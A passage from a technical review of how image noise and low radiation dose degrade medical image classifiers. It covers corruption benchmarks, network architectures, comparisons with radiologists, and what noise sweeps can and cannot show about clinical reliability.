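Training on a range of noise levels may reduce the degradation, because a flexible network can learn to use fine detail in clean images and rely less on it in noisy ones. Ahmadyar and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the scores from five networks, each trained at a different dose. The combined classifier had an AUC of 0.981 on a mixture of doses, but they chose the weights that worked best on test data, so this figure is probably too high. On images from another hospital, the AUC was 0.854.

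### Removing noise before classification

Denoising can help a classifier by making noisy images more like its training images, but it can't restore lost information. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising*, using simulated nuclear medicine images in which the task was to detect a small bright spot against a varying background. They trained denoising networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured how well several mathematical observers could detect the spot before and after denoising.

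The denoised images looked much closer to the noise-free originals. One type of denoiser raised SSIM from 0.366 to 0.937 with 3 layers and to 0.954 with 13. But an approximation of the ideal observer had a lower AUC on the denoised images than on the noisy ones, and adding layers to the denoiser lowered it further. In a separate experiment with simpler denoisers, another observer's AUC fell from 0.638 on the noisy images to 0.616 after a 15-layer denoiser.

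A weak classifier with few layers did detect the spot better after a three-layer denoiser had processed the images. The benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues used a deeper classifier or a deeper denoiser. A weak classifier can gain when a denoiser does part of the processing, while a stronger one may already be using information that the denoiser removes.

Small lesions are especially at risk from denoising. Many denoisers are trained to minimise the mean squared error, which, like PSNR, hardly changes when a small lesion disappears. Li and colleagues found that as the denoiser gained layers, detection fell faster for small spots and did not fall significantly for the largest.

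A simpler approach is to remove the finest detail from every image. *RoMIA*, a method from Purdue University for making chest-radiograph classifiers more robust, removes as much high-frequency content as possible while keeping AUC on a sample of the training images within 0.005 of its original value. It also trains the network on altered images and a few radiographs from another source. Together, these steps improved AUC by 3% to 5% on smartphone photographs of radiographs. The main problems in such photographs include glare and distortion, so the result is only indirect evidence about X-ray noise. Because the 0.005 limit applies to average performance, a classifier could stay within it and still lose the ability to detect a rare, small abnormality.

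## Differences between network types, and between networks and radiologists

Besides the training method, the design of the network may affect how well a classifier performs on noisy images. Researchers usually compare designs with a corruption benchmark, which applies the same kinds of damage to the same test images for every network.

### How a corruption benchmark scores a network

Most medical benchmarks follow one made for photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five fixed severities, to the test photographs of a large public collection. Three are types of noise: Gaussian, shot (Poisson) and impulse, which is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Networks should not train on these corruptions, so the benchmark tests how well networks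 trained on clean images handle them.

For each corruption, the corruption error (CE) compares a network's errors with those of a reference network:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the shares of images that the network gets wrong at the five severities, and R₁ to R₅ are the reference network's shares. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over all the corruptions, usually given as a percentage. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the reference. A later one, ResNet-50, had an mCE of 76.7, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its CE for the three kinds of noise was between 80 and 83.

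Dividing by the reference's error rates stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference will do, but the choice can change which network comes out ahead. Suppose network A gets 50% of noisy images and 20% of blurred images wrong, and network B gets 30% and 35% wrong. If the reference gets 80% of the noisy images and 40% of the blurred ones wrong, A does better, with an mCE of 56 to B's 63. If the reference gets 40% and 80% wrong, B does better, with an mCE of 59 to A's 75.

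A network can also have a low mCE because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error from every term, for both the network and the reference. By that measure, networks did not become more robust from AlexNet to ResNet, and may have become slightly less so.

### MedMNIST-C

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applies this design to 12 medical datasets of 224 × 224 pixel images. It adds Gaussian, Poisson, impulse and speckle noise to chest radiographs. Because many of the datasets are unbalanced, the benchmark replaces ordinary error with balanced error, which gives every class equal weight. Balanced error is one minus balanced accuracy, which in a two-class task is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

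The table gives averages over all the datasets and three training runs. The last two columns are error scores relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Error score, all corruptions | Error score, noise only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93 | 87 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 132 | 110 |
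| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 115 | 124 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76 | 50 |

DenseNet121 did better than ResNet50 across all corruptions combined but worse on noise, so a hospital concerned mainly with noise in low-dose images would pick the wrong one if it went by the overall score. The vision transformer made half as many errors as AlexNet on noisy images, a bigger advantage than it had overall.

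Using AlexNet as the reference can also distort a network's score. VGG16 lost less balanced accuracy than AlexNet on average (14.6 percentage points compared with 15.8), yet its relative error score of 114 makes it look less robust. This can happen because the benchmark divides each network's decline by AlexNet's on each dataset before averaging the ratios. If AlexNet barely declined on one dataset, the divisor there is tiny, and a modest decline in VGG16 becomes a very large ratio.

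### MediMeta-C and what an average hides

*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduced MediMeta-C, which applies seven corruptions, including Gaussian and impulse noise, to five datasets. The paper describes the images as high-resolution but gives no pixel size, so it is unclear how much noise remained after the images were resized for the networks.

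They tested vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class and choosing the closest match. The baseline was CLIP, a general model trained on 400 million photographs and captions. They also created RobustMedCLIP by adapting a medical model with a small set of clean images. The table shows its results on the chest radiographs in MedMNIST-C, where the task is to detect pneumonia. Accuracies on damaged images are averaged over five severity levels.

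| Damage | RobustMedCLIP accuracy | CLIP accuracy | CE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.0% | 56.3% | |
| Brightness | 88.1% | 55.1% | 27 |
| Zoom blur | 86.3% | 41.2% | 23 |
| Motion blur | 79.3% | 52.9% | 44 |
| Contrast | 73.5% | 59.6% | 66 |
| Pixelation | 70.0% | 38.9% | 49 |
| Gaussian noise | 40.8% | 47.5% | 113 |
| Impulse noise | 37.8% | 41.1% | 106 |

RobustMedCLIP had the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) of the five models on these radiographs, at 61, but it failed on the noisy ones. Its accuracy under impulse noise was almost exactly 37.5%, the same as a program that called every patient healthy, because 234 of the 624 radiographs in the standard test set are normal. This suggests that the model missed nearly every case of pneumonia.

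Useless models can also look perfectly robust. On the MediMeta-C chest images, where the classes are normal, bacterial and viral, the model UniMedCLIP had an accuracy of 37.5% on clean images and under both kinds of noise. It probably labelled every image normal. Noise can't lower the accuracy of a classifier whose output doesn't depend on the image, so a benchmark result should be reported with the clean accuracy and the accuracy of giving the same answer for every image.

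### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, while a vision transformer cuts it into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side. The transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list using the lists from all the other patches. Each number in a patch's initial list is a weighted sum of all 256 pixels in the patch, compared with nine for a 3 × 3 filter, and summing that many pixels can average out a lot of noise.

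That might explain the transformer's good result in MedMNIST-C, but filter size can't be the only factor. VGG16 uses only 3 × 3 filters, yet noise affected it less than AlexNet, whose first filters are 11 × 11. Batch normalisation may also contribute, since noise can shift the values inside a network away from the averages recorded in training. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 use it and had the worst noise scores, while AlexNet, VGG16 and the transformer in their usual forms do not use it. On photographs, however, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 improved its Gaussian noise score from 89 to 82. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set may matter, as some of the medical datasets are very small.

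*Vision Transformers are More Robust to Real-World Medical Image Variations* (Chan, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison on chest radiographs. A DenseNet121 and a transformer, DeiT-B, were trained on 77,358 images to predict 14 disease labels, and both had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.79 on unaltered test images. After changes such as rotation, resizing, and altered brightness or contrast, the transformer had a significantly higher AUC in most cases and changed fewer of its predictions. None of the changes was random noise, so the study is evidence only that transformers are more robust to differences in image processing.

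### The bone-fracture study

In *Pre-trained Under Noise*, Hoover, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of noise on classifiers of bone radiographs, which were shrunk to 180 × 180 pixels. They took three networks pretrained on photographs and trained parts of each on clean radiographs until its accuracy passed 95%. They also built a simple convolutional network as a baseline. The table shows which layers were trained on the radiographs and how accuracy changed under Gaussian noise at a level of 0.001.

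| Network | Layers trained on radiographs | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EfficientNetV2-S | Last three feature layers and classifier | 98.6% | 47.0% |
| ResNet50 | Third and fourth feature layers and classifier | 95.1% | 47.0% |
| VGG16 | Classifier only | 95.7% | 83.8% |
| Simple network | All | 92.1% | 50.0% |

EfficientNet and ResNet50 ended with the same accuracy, 47.04%, as would be expected if both assigned every image to the same class. Hoover and colleagues report that precision and recall fell to zero in the more complex networks, which means those networks missed every fracture if fracture was the positive class.

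They conclude that complex networks are more brittle and recommend VGG16 for clinics with poor equipment, but the study's design doesn't support such a general conclusion. VGG16 was the only network that kept all its original feature layers, so its advantage could come mainly from the training method rather than the architecture. Identically trained networks can also differ greatly in their response to noise, and the study appears to have compared only one network of each type.

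The size of the noise is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't define its scale. If 0.001 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 8 grey steps out of 255, a little more than the strongest noise in the wrist-fracture study. If it is a standard deviation, the noise is only a quarter of a grey step. ResNet50 fell from 88.9% to 48.8% at a level of 0.00005, which is less than 2 grey steps even if the levels are variances, while the wrist classifier lost only about 3 percentage points at 2 steps.

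### The role of pretraining

A network's earlier training can matter as much as its design. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, trained two convolutional networks and two transformers on chest radiographs, then altered the test images in steps by changing brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens the mid-greys). They did not add noise.

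The transformers' sensitivity and false-alarm rates were much more stable than those of the convolutional networks. When Islam and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch instead of pretraining it on photographs, it lost much of that stability. Its AUC on clean images fell by only about 0.01, so an ordinary test on clean images would not have revealed the problem. Islam and colleagues conclude that pretraining may contribute more to robustness than the choice of architecture. For all the networks, AUC stayed fairly steady while sensitivity and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold shifted, as also happened between mammography machines.

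Results from image segmentation suggest that keeping as much of a network's pretraining as possible is not always best, although the preceding finding and the VGG16 result point the other way. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting two large segmentation models to medical images. Retraining all the weights gave the smallest average loss of overlap under damage, 0.025. LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them, gave the largest, 0.048.

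### Foundation models and multimodal models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, often with text. Some classifiers leave this model unchanged and learn only from its embedding, the list of numbers it condenses each image into. A multimodal model accepts images and text together and can answer a written question about a scan.

Results from 2026 vary with the task. In *MedProbCLIP* (2026), models matched chest radiographs with their written reports. Gaussian noise harmed performance more than blur, rotation, or changes in brightness and contrast did, and even mild noise substantially reduced every model's performance.

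Multimodal models answering multiple-choice questions lost much less accuracy. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on 24,894 questions about seven types of medical image. Three radiologists set two severities for each kind of damage, one that left the diagnostic features intact and one that made diagnosis difficult but still feasible. The table gives accuracy on the noisy images, averaged over both severities.

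| Models | Accuracy with noise | Loss, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 66.2% | 3.2 |
| Nine commercial models, average | 62.2% | 3.1 |
| 21 open general models, average | 54.1% | 3.5 |
| Ten specialised medical models, average | 58.8% | 2.7 |

Medical training added little protection. The losses were small partly because the radiologists had removed any question whose answer the damage completely hid. The results cover noise that leaves an image readable, so they give little evidence about the point at which the models would fail. Newer versions of several of these models have since come out.

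Liu and colleagues also asked each model the same question ten times and used the consistency of its answers as a measure of confidence. Across all kinds of damage, confidence stayed high while accuracy fell, so repeating a question is a poor way to tell whether an image is too noisy for the model.

Cui and colleagues found a much larger loss in one model. They adjusted each type of damage to the same five SSIM ranges and asked five multimodal models questions about the images. Averaged over all types of damage, accuracy fell by 36.1 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 67.0%, and by less than 8 points for the others. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by type. The most harmful types, motion blur and Gaussian blur, lowered accuracy by about 8 points, but the losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma would put the five-model average for all types at about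 9 or more.

Noise reduced performance most when a model had to locate a structure or lesion. After training with LoRA to draw a box around the target, the medical models lost 32.6 points under Gaussian noise. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the right area closely enough, so a model can fail this test even if it still recognises roughly what the image shows.

None of these tests would show that a model already misses some lesions on clean images. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) makes this criticism of robustness studies in general, because they measure only how far accuracy falls. If the embedding has lost the signal from a small nodule, adding noise cannot make the classifier worse at finding it, so the model will look robust.

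### Twelve radiologists and a network

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Algorithm to Varying Imaging Conditions*, gave a network and 12 radiologists the same 640 CT images of a phantom. Half of the images contained a faint disc, 5 or 9 mm wide and 10 Hounsfield units brighter than a uniform background. The scanner took the images at four exposures, from 200 to 26 mAs. The network had been trained on 10,000 images made from a different phantom at 200 mAs, with artificial discs, so its training included no lower-dose images.

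| Exposure | Network, 9 mm | Radiologists, 9 mm | Network, 5 mm | Radiologists, 5 mm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 mAs | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 0.661 |
| 100 mAs | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.820 | 0.577 |
| 50 mAs | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.615 | 0.549 |
| 26 mAs | 0.965 | 0.602 | 0.658 | 0.541 |

For the larger discs, the radiologists' AUC fell from nearly perfect to little better than chance, while the network's fell by only 0.033. The network's result shows that the information was still in the images at 26 mAs, so lost information can't explain the radiologists' decline.

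Noise still degraded the network's performance. Its results for 5 mm discs are close to the radiologists' results for 9 mm discs at every dose. Both declined in much the same way, but the network could work with a weaker signal. If detectability is proportional to diameter divided by noise, making a disc 1.8 times as wide improves detectability as much as multiplying the dose by about 3.2. This is a rough estimate because CT noise is not white.

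The task suited the network, which had been trained on 10,000 images, while the radiologists had two tutorials of ten questions each. The images contained no anatomy, so the radiologists could not use their knowledge of it. Kim and colleagues warn that normal structures in a real body can be mistaken for lesions, and that the training and test images were very similar.

### Readers of dark-field radiographs

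Radiologists tolerated a large dose cut much better in a study of real patients. In *Assessment of emphysema with simulated low-dose dark-field radiography* (Bast, Schick and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for emphysema, a disease that destroys the lung's air sacs, in 93 people. They saw a dark-field image and an ordinary radiograph side by side. Their AUC was 0.86 at full dose, 0.85 at both 50% and 40%, 0.84 at 30% and 0.82 at 20%.

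Only the last of these differed significantly from full dose (P = 0.048), and the difference would not be significant after correcting for four comparisons. The simulation also produced stripes that don't appear in real low-dose images of a phantom, and these may have caused some of the decline. All the readers began with the 20% images and worked up to full dose, with at least two weeks between rounds, so practice or memory could have improved the later results and exaggerated the effect of dose.

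Bast and colleagues tested a simple calculation rather than a neural network. It divides the total dark-field signal over the lungs by the estimated lung volume. Its AUC was 0.85 at every dose, and the best threshold hardly changed. Adding up the signal over such a large area cancels most of the random noise. The comparison with the readers isn't exact, because the calculation was tested on separating people with no emphysema from those with at least a mild form, while the readers also assessed 22 people who had only traces.

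### Why people and networks fail at different noise levels

A reader looking for a faint disc in an unknown place has to tell it apart from chance clusters of bright pixels. Each image in the phantom study was 5 cm wide, with room for about 30 separate positions for a 9 mm disc. Suppose the disc raises the total brightness at its position by 4 standard deviations of the noise. The brightest of 30 empty positions is typically about 2 standard deviations above average, so the disc stands out. At 26 mAs the noise is 2.8 times as strong, so the disc raises the brightness by only 1.4 standard deviations, and the brightest empty position is usually brighter. Performance can therefore collapse over a fairly narrow range of doses, and a small difference in efficiency determines where in that range a reader fails.

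People lose some efficiency before they make any decision, because they see the pixel values as shades of grey on a screen. A network receives the values as numbers and can learn exactly how to weight them. In the phantom study, the display covered 100 Hounsfield units, so the disc differed from its background by a tenth of the visible range.

People do better than networks when noise makes an image look unfamiliar but leaves the important features visible. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which people recognised noisy or blurred photographs better than convolutional networks did, even after the networks had trained on such images. In a medical example, the nodule detector that Tsuchiya and colleagues tested apparently failed to identify the lungs at a dose where radiologists could still see most of the nodules. Whether people or networks fail first therefore depends on the task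 and on which step of the program the noise disrupts.

### What a fair comparison needs

The network and the radiologists should see the same noisy images, with the same random draw of noise. An equal comparison also requires the same resolution. If a network receives a radiograph shrunk to 224 pixels wide and the radiologist reads it at 2,000, the network's copy has less noise per pixel but also less fine detail. Giving radiologists the shrunken image would make the comparison equal, but it would measure how well they read images much smaller than the ones they normally use. A researcher who wants to know which performs better in practice should let each use its normal resolution and add the noise before any shrinking.

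A fair comparison also requires asking the network and the radiologists the same question. In the phantom study, both judged only whether a disc was present. Kim and colleagues could use heat maps to check that the network was responding to the right place, but they could not tell whether a radiologist who answered correctly had seen the disc or a patch of noise. Asking both to mark the location would have shown whether each had found the disc.

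A network that has trained on thousands of examples of an artificial task also has an advantage over a radiologist who is new to it. Readers should see images at different doses in a mixed order, so that practice doesn't favour one dose. A comparison needs several trained networks and several readers, because results vary between training runs and between people.

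## What a noise sweep can and cannot show about clinical reliability

Researchers often run noise sweeps to learn whether a classifier will work in a clinic. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), for example, tests a compact vision transformer on artificially degraded medical images and treats the results as relevant to deployment. The step from "performance held up in the sweep" to "the classifier is reliable in clinics" depends on five premises:

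1. Simulated noise affects the classifier as real noise would.
2. The tested range covers the noise that clinics produce.
3. Noise does the same harm alone as it does alongside other faults in the image.
4. The test patients and their recorded diagnoses represent practice.
5. A small change in AUC means little harm to patients.

The conclusion holds only if all five are true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59%.

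### Simulated noise and real noise

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the phantom that Peng and colleagues scanned repeatedly. Simulated noise changed the network's predictions about as often as real noise did. Four measures of the noise distribution, including spread and asymmetry, also agreed to within 2% between simulated and real noise.

However, Peng and colleagues built the simulation from 20 other scans of the same slices on the same scanner. Researchers can't scan a patient 20 times for an experiment, so they have to estimate the patient's noise from a single image or use noise measured on a phantom. Erenstein and colleagues used a phantom, with one calibration at a tube voltage of 100 kilovolts for every patient. They acknowledge that their simulation ignores differences in equipment, body type and distance from the X-ray tube. It may be adequate for a population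 average but wrong for many individual images.

An imperfect noise simulation can still give the right answer if its errors don't affect the classifier's performance. Researchers can check this by running the sweep twice, once with fine-grained noise and once with coarse-grained noise of the same strength at the classifier's input. If performance falls by about the same amount both times, the exact texture of the noise matters little. Otherwise, they need noise measured on the detector in question.

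Real images taken at two doses avoid the problem. For radiographs, Erenstein and colleagues suggest using human cadavers, which can be X-rayed many times without risk. For CT, *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction for Lung-RADS* describes 40 patients who had two chest scans in succession, at average doses of 0.96 and 0.12 mGy. A computer program detected 72.1% of nodules 4 mm or larger at the higher dose and 67.4% at the lower (P = 0.50).

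Those figures fit a sample of 43 nodules, of which the program found 31 at the higher dose and 29 at the lower, missing two it had found before and finding no new ones. That is encouraging for an eightfold dose cut, but with so few nodules, a rough 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 11. Both sets of images also used deep learning reconstruction to reduce noise. The phantom results from Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that a program could do much worse at a very low dose without this reconstruction.

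### The noise levels that clinics produce

A degradation curve shows performance at each noise level, but the images from a clinic vary in noise. Researchers can predict average accuracy in a clinic by multiplying the accuracy at each level by the share of images at that level and adding the results.

In the wrist-fracture study, accuracy was 91.1%, 86.9% and 77.3% when the grey noise had an SD of 1, 3 and 6 grey steps. At those accuracies, the classifier would average 90.5% in a clinic with 90%, 8% and 2% of its images at the three noise levels, and 87.1% in a clinic with 50%, 30% and 20%.

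Hospitals already record much of the information needed to estimate the mixture. Erenstein and colleagues extracted the tube voltage, exposure and exposure index from their radiograph files. But they defined dose cuts relative to each image's original exposure, so a 75% cut produces more noise in an image that was already underexposed. Their results therefore cover a fourfold drop in dose from current practice but don't show which absolute exposures are safe.

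The range of noise levels also determines how much we can learn from a pass or a failure. Suppose 20% of classifiers are unreliable in clinics, and tests at three noise levels produce the failure rates below, which are invented.

| Noise level | Reliable classifiers that fail | Unreliable classifiers that fail | Chance of being unreliable after failing | Chance of being unreliable after passing |
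|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mild | 1% | 10% | 71% | 19% |
| Worst level the clinic produces | 5% | 60% | 75% | 10% |
| Extreme | 98% | 99% | 20% | 11% |

A classifier that fails at extreme noise still has a 20% chance of being unreliable, because almost every classifier fails there. Passing at mild noise only lowers that chance to 19%, because almost every classifier passes. The most useful noise level to test is the worst one the clinic produces, because that is where reliable and unreliable classifiers are most likely to give different results.

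The CT experiment by Peng and colleagues shows how much the range of noise levels tested can matter. At 25 mAs, the scanner's lowest setting and one typical of screening, real noise changed the network's answer for 18% of the brain and neck scans. At a simulated 12.5 mAs, the figure rose to 88.6%. Only the 18% is relevant to patients on that scanner. It is still a bad result, but a headline figure from the lowest simulated dose would make the network look almost useless.

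### How noise travels with illness

A noise sweep changes only the noise in an image. In hospitals, images rarely differ in just one way. A patient who can't stand may have a radiograph taken in bed, at an angle, with a shallow breath and several tubes across the chest.

Some evidence suggests that noise does no extra harm in AP images, which tend to show sicker patients. When Erenstein and colleagues separated the views, simulated dose cuts changed AUC by an average of 0.007 in the larger AP images and 0.015 in the larger PA images. But shrinking the images left so little noise that this was a weak test of whether noise and other faults make each other worse.

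X-ray images of thicker bodies can be expected to be noisier, because more tissue removes more photons. At the energies used in radiography, each centimetre of soft tissue removes roughly 18% of the photons that reach it. If a pixel would have received 1,000 photons, an extra 5 cm of tissue leaves about 370, and the SNR falls from 31.6 to 19.2. Staff or the machine can raise the exposure to compensate, but a thicker body also scatters more photons. Scattered photons arrive from the wrong direction, so they add noise but no information about the anatomy.

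The earlier lesion removes 50 of 1,000 photons, or 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. If 1,000 scattered photons also reach the same pixel, the lesion still removes 50, but the standard deviation rises from 31.6 to 44.7. The lesion then stands out by only 1.1 standard deviations, although the recorded exposure has doubled.

The AP images had higher recorded exposures than the PA images, including a higher exposure index, but exposure records alone can't show whether the sicker patients' radiographs were more or less noisy. Staff often take bedside images without the grid that blocks scattered photons, so a high exposure index doesn't guarantee a clear view of the anatomy.

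Lower contrast can also make a classifier more vulnerable to added noise. Suppose a lesion has a detectability index of 4 in a good image, which gives an ideal observer an AUC of 0.998. Making the noise 1.5 times as strong lowers AUC to 0.970, a loss of about 0.03. If scatter has already halved the lesion's contrast, the same increase in noise lowers AUC from 0.921 to 0.827, a loss of about 0.09. A sweep on good images would underestimate the loss on these low-contrast images by a factor of about three.

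Researchers can partly address this objection by adding noise to AP images separately, or by varying noise and contrast together, but they can't reproduce every combination of faults. Comparing a hospital's noisy images with its clean ones instead of simulating noise wouldn't help either, because the patients would also differ. Lower sensitivity in the noisy group could come from the noise, the positioning or the patients' other illnesses.

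### New patients and new hospitals

Islam and colleagues provide some support for the fourth premise. They trained networks on CheXpert, a US collection of chest radiographs, and tested them on altered images from CheXpert and from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital. Changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur affected sensitivity and false-alarm rates in much the same way in both collections.

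Performance on the unaltered images carried over less well. For recognising radiographs with no abnormal finding, one network's AUC was 0.87 to 0.88 in CheXpert, depending on the patient group, and 0.81 to 0.84 in MIMIC-CXR. For fluid around the lung, AUC was slightly higher at the new hospital. A sweep can therefore give a fair idea of how a classifier responds to a change in the image, even at a new hospital, but not of how well it will perform there on unaltered images. Islam and colleagues added no random noise, so their results are only indirect evidence about noise.

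An average can also hide a problem in one group of patients. In the dose-reduction study, the 75% cut lowered the AUC for pneumonia in the larger images from 0.791 to 0.767 in women, but only from 0.759 to 0.752 in men. This difference did not appear in the smaller images, so it may be due to chance, but it is still a good reason to plan subgroup analyses in advance.

Errors in the recorded diagnoses make noise look less harmful than it is. Suppose a share a of the images labelled diseased are really healthy, and a share b of those labelled healthy are really diseased. If the errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores within each true group, then

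measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

If 10% of the diagnoses are wrong in both the diseased and healthy groups, every change in AUC shrinks by a fifth, so a true fall of 0.05 appears as 0.04. The problem is worse when the diagnosis comes from a radiologist's reading of the same radiograph. If the radiologist missed a faint lesion, that patient is labelled healthy at every noise level, and the sweep can't show how noise affects the detection of such lesions.

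### Does robustness to artificial damage carry over to real changes?

Some of the most direct tests of this question used everyday photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 networks on artificially damaged photographs and on several sets of new, unaltered ones. One of the new sets, ImageNetV2, came from repeating the procedure that produced the original test set.

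Networks that did better on the original photographs also did better on the new ones, almost without exception. Taori and colleagues therefore had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They defined a network's effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on original images),

where β is the accuracy on new images that one would expect from an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the originals. Suppose a network scores 80% on the original images and 70% on the new ones. If ordinary networks that score 80% on the originals usually score 68% on the new ones, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

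Among networks with special training or more training data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. No single kind of artificial corruption consistently predicted performance on all the new test sets. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, though not always and not by much.

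The more recent *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found a very strong correlation between performance on artificially damaged images and performance on real images taken in bad weather and poor light, and concluded that researchers don't need to collect real images of these conditions.

Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Artificial fog resembles real fog, whereas the new photographs in ImageNetV2 differed from the old ones in subtler ways that no filter was designed to imitate. The studies also correlated different measures. The 2025 study compared raw performance, and better networks score higher on almost any test.

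Three invented networks show the difference:

| Network | Original images | Artificially damaged images | New real images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| C, trained to resist noise | 80% | 70% | 68% |

Across many networks like A and B, the score on damaged images would predict the score on new images very well. But C's extra 10 points on damaged images don't raise its score on new ones, so a hospital couldn't use the sweep to tell whether B or C works better on its patients.

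Neither study used medical images, so the size of these correlations may not apply to radiographs, but the reasoning does. A noise sweep is most likely to predict performance at a new hospital if extra noise is the main difference there. It is much less useful if the patients, positioning or equipment also differ. The COVID-19 experiments by Mai and Hall are consistent with this, since training with noise helped only a little on images from outside collections.

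### From AUC to missed patients

The fifth premise is the easiest to check with arithmetic. In the dose-reduction study, the largest fall in AUC on a complete test set was from 0.777 to 0.760, for pneumonia. The table compares that fall with a small downward shift in all the scores. It assumes that 10,000 patients have a chest radiograph, that 10% of them have pneumonia, and that the hospital sets the threshold to give a specificity of 70% on ordinary images. It also assumes that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread in patients with and without pneumonia.

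| | AUC | Sensitivity | Missed, of 1,000 with pneumonia | False alarms, of 9,000 without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original images | 0.777 | 71.0% | 290 | 2,700 |
| Less separation, specificity still 70% | 0.760 | 68.2% | 318 | 2,700 |
| Every score falls by a quarter of an SD | 0.777 | 61.9% | 381 | 1,974 |

The general formula is

extra missed cases = patients × share with the disease × fall in sensitivity.

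In the second row, AUC falls by only 0.017, but there are 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.028 = 28 more missed cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those patients next. The third row is worse, with 91 more missed cases and no change in AUC.

The total also depends on which patients have the noisy images. Suppose noise affects 2,000 of the 10,000 patients and lowers sensitivity by 10 percentage points in that group. If pneumonia is equally common in both groups, 200 of the affected patients have it, and the classifier misses 20 more cases. If the noisy group contains half of the pneumonia cases, or 500, because sicker patients have worse images, it misses 50 more. An average over randomly chosen test images would give the lower figure.

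False alarms can be just as important. *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT* describes a program applied to the scans of 870 emergency patients. It found 104 nodules that at least two of three chest radiologists confirmed, while the emergency radiologists had originally reported 18 that met the same standard. The program also produced 1,758 false positives, or about 17 for every confirmed nodule, while the radiologists produced 41. Reporting sensitivity alone would have made the program look like a simple improvement. The patients had no standard-dose scans for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the false positives were due to noise.

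If a radiologist also reads every image, the radiologist will catch some of the cases the classifier misses. For example, if the radiologist detects 70% of the 28 extra cases, both would miss about 8. That number would be higher if noise hid the same lesions from the radiologist and the classifier, so it can't be calculated from their separate sensitivities. Measuring it requires a study of radiologists working with the classifier on noisy images.

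### What a sweep does establish

A noise sweep is still useful despite these objections, mainly because each patient serves as their own control. The anatomy and the diagnosis stay the same, so any systematic change in the classifier's output must come from what the software did to the image. This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison between two hospitals, although the measured effect may include side effects of the simulation, such as clipping.

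A sweep can also rank classifiers under stated conditions, but the order can change with the level of damage. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows this for everyday photographs with seven levels of altered contrast, and notes that an overall average hides such changes. A hospital should therefore compare classifiers at the noise levels it expects, rather than by an average that includes noise levels it will never encounter.

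Third, a sweep can identify a failure level, the amount of noise at which performance crosses a preset limit. Peng and colleagues simulated a wide range of doses and found that their network began to misclassify leg and foot scans at 100 mAs, brain and neck scans at 225 mAs and chest scans at 325 mAs. The last two levels are above the 200 mAs that the hospital usually uses for high-quality scans. In real scans of the phantom at 200 mAs, the network misclassified 2 of 150 chest images.

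This result is a useful warning. Concluding that a classifier is reliable requires all five premises, but concluding that it has a problem requires only that the noise is realistic, that clinics produce that much of it, and that the resulting errors matter. The test patients don't have to represent everyone, because a failure in one kind of patient is reason enough to investigate. Even so, Peng and colleagues point out that they demonstrated the problem only in a phantom and haven't confirmed it in patients.

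### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic classifiers as medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI. Most reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

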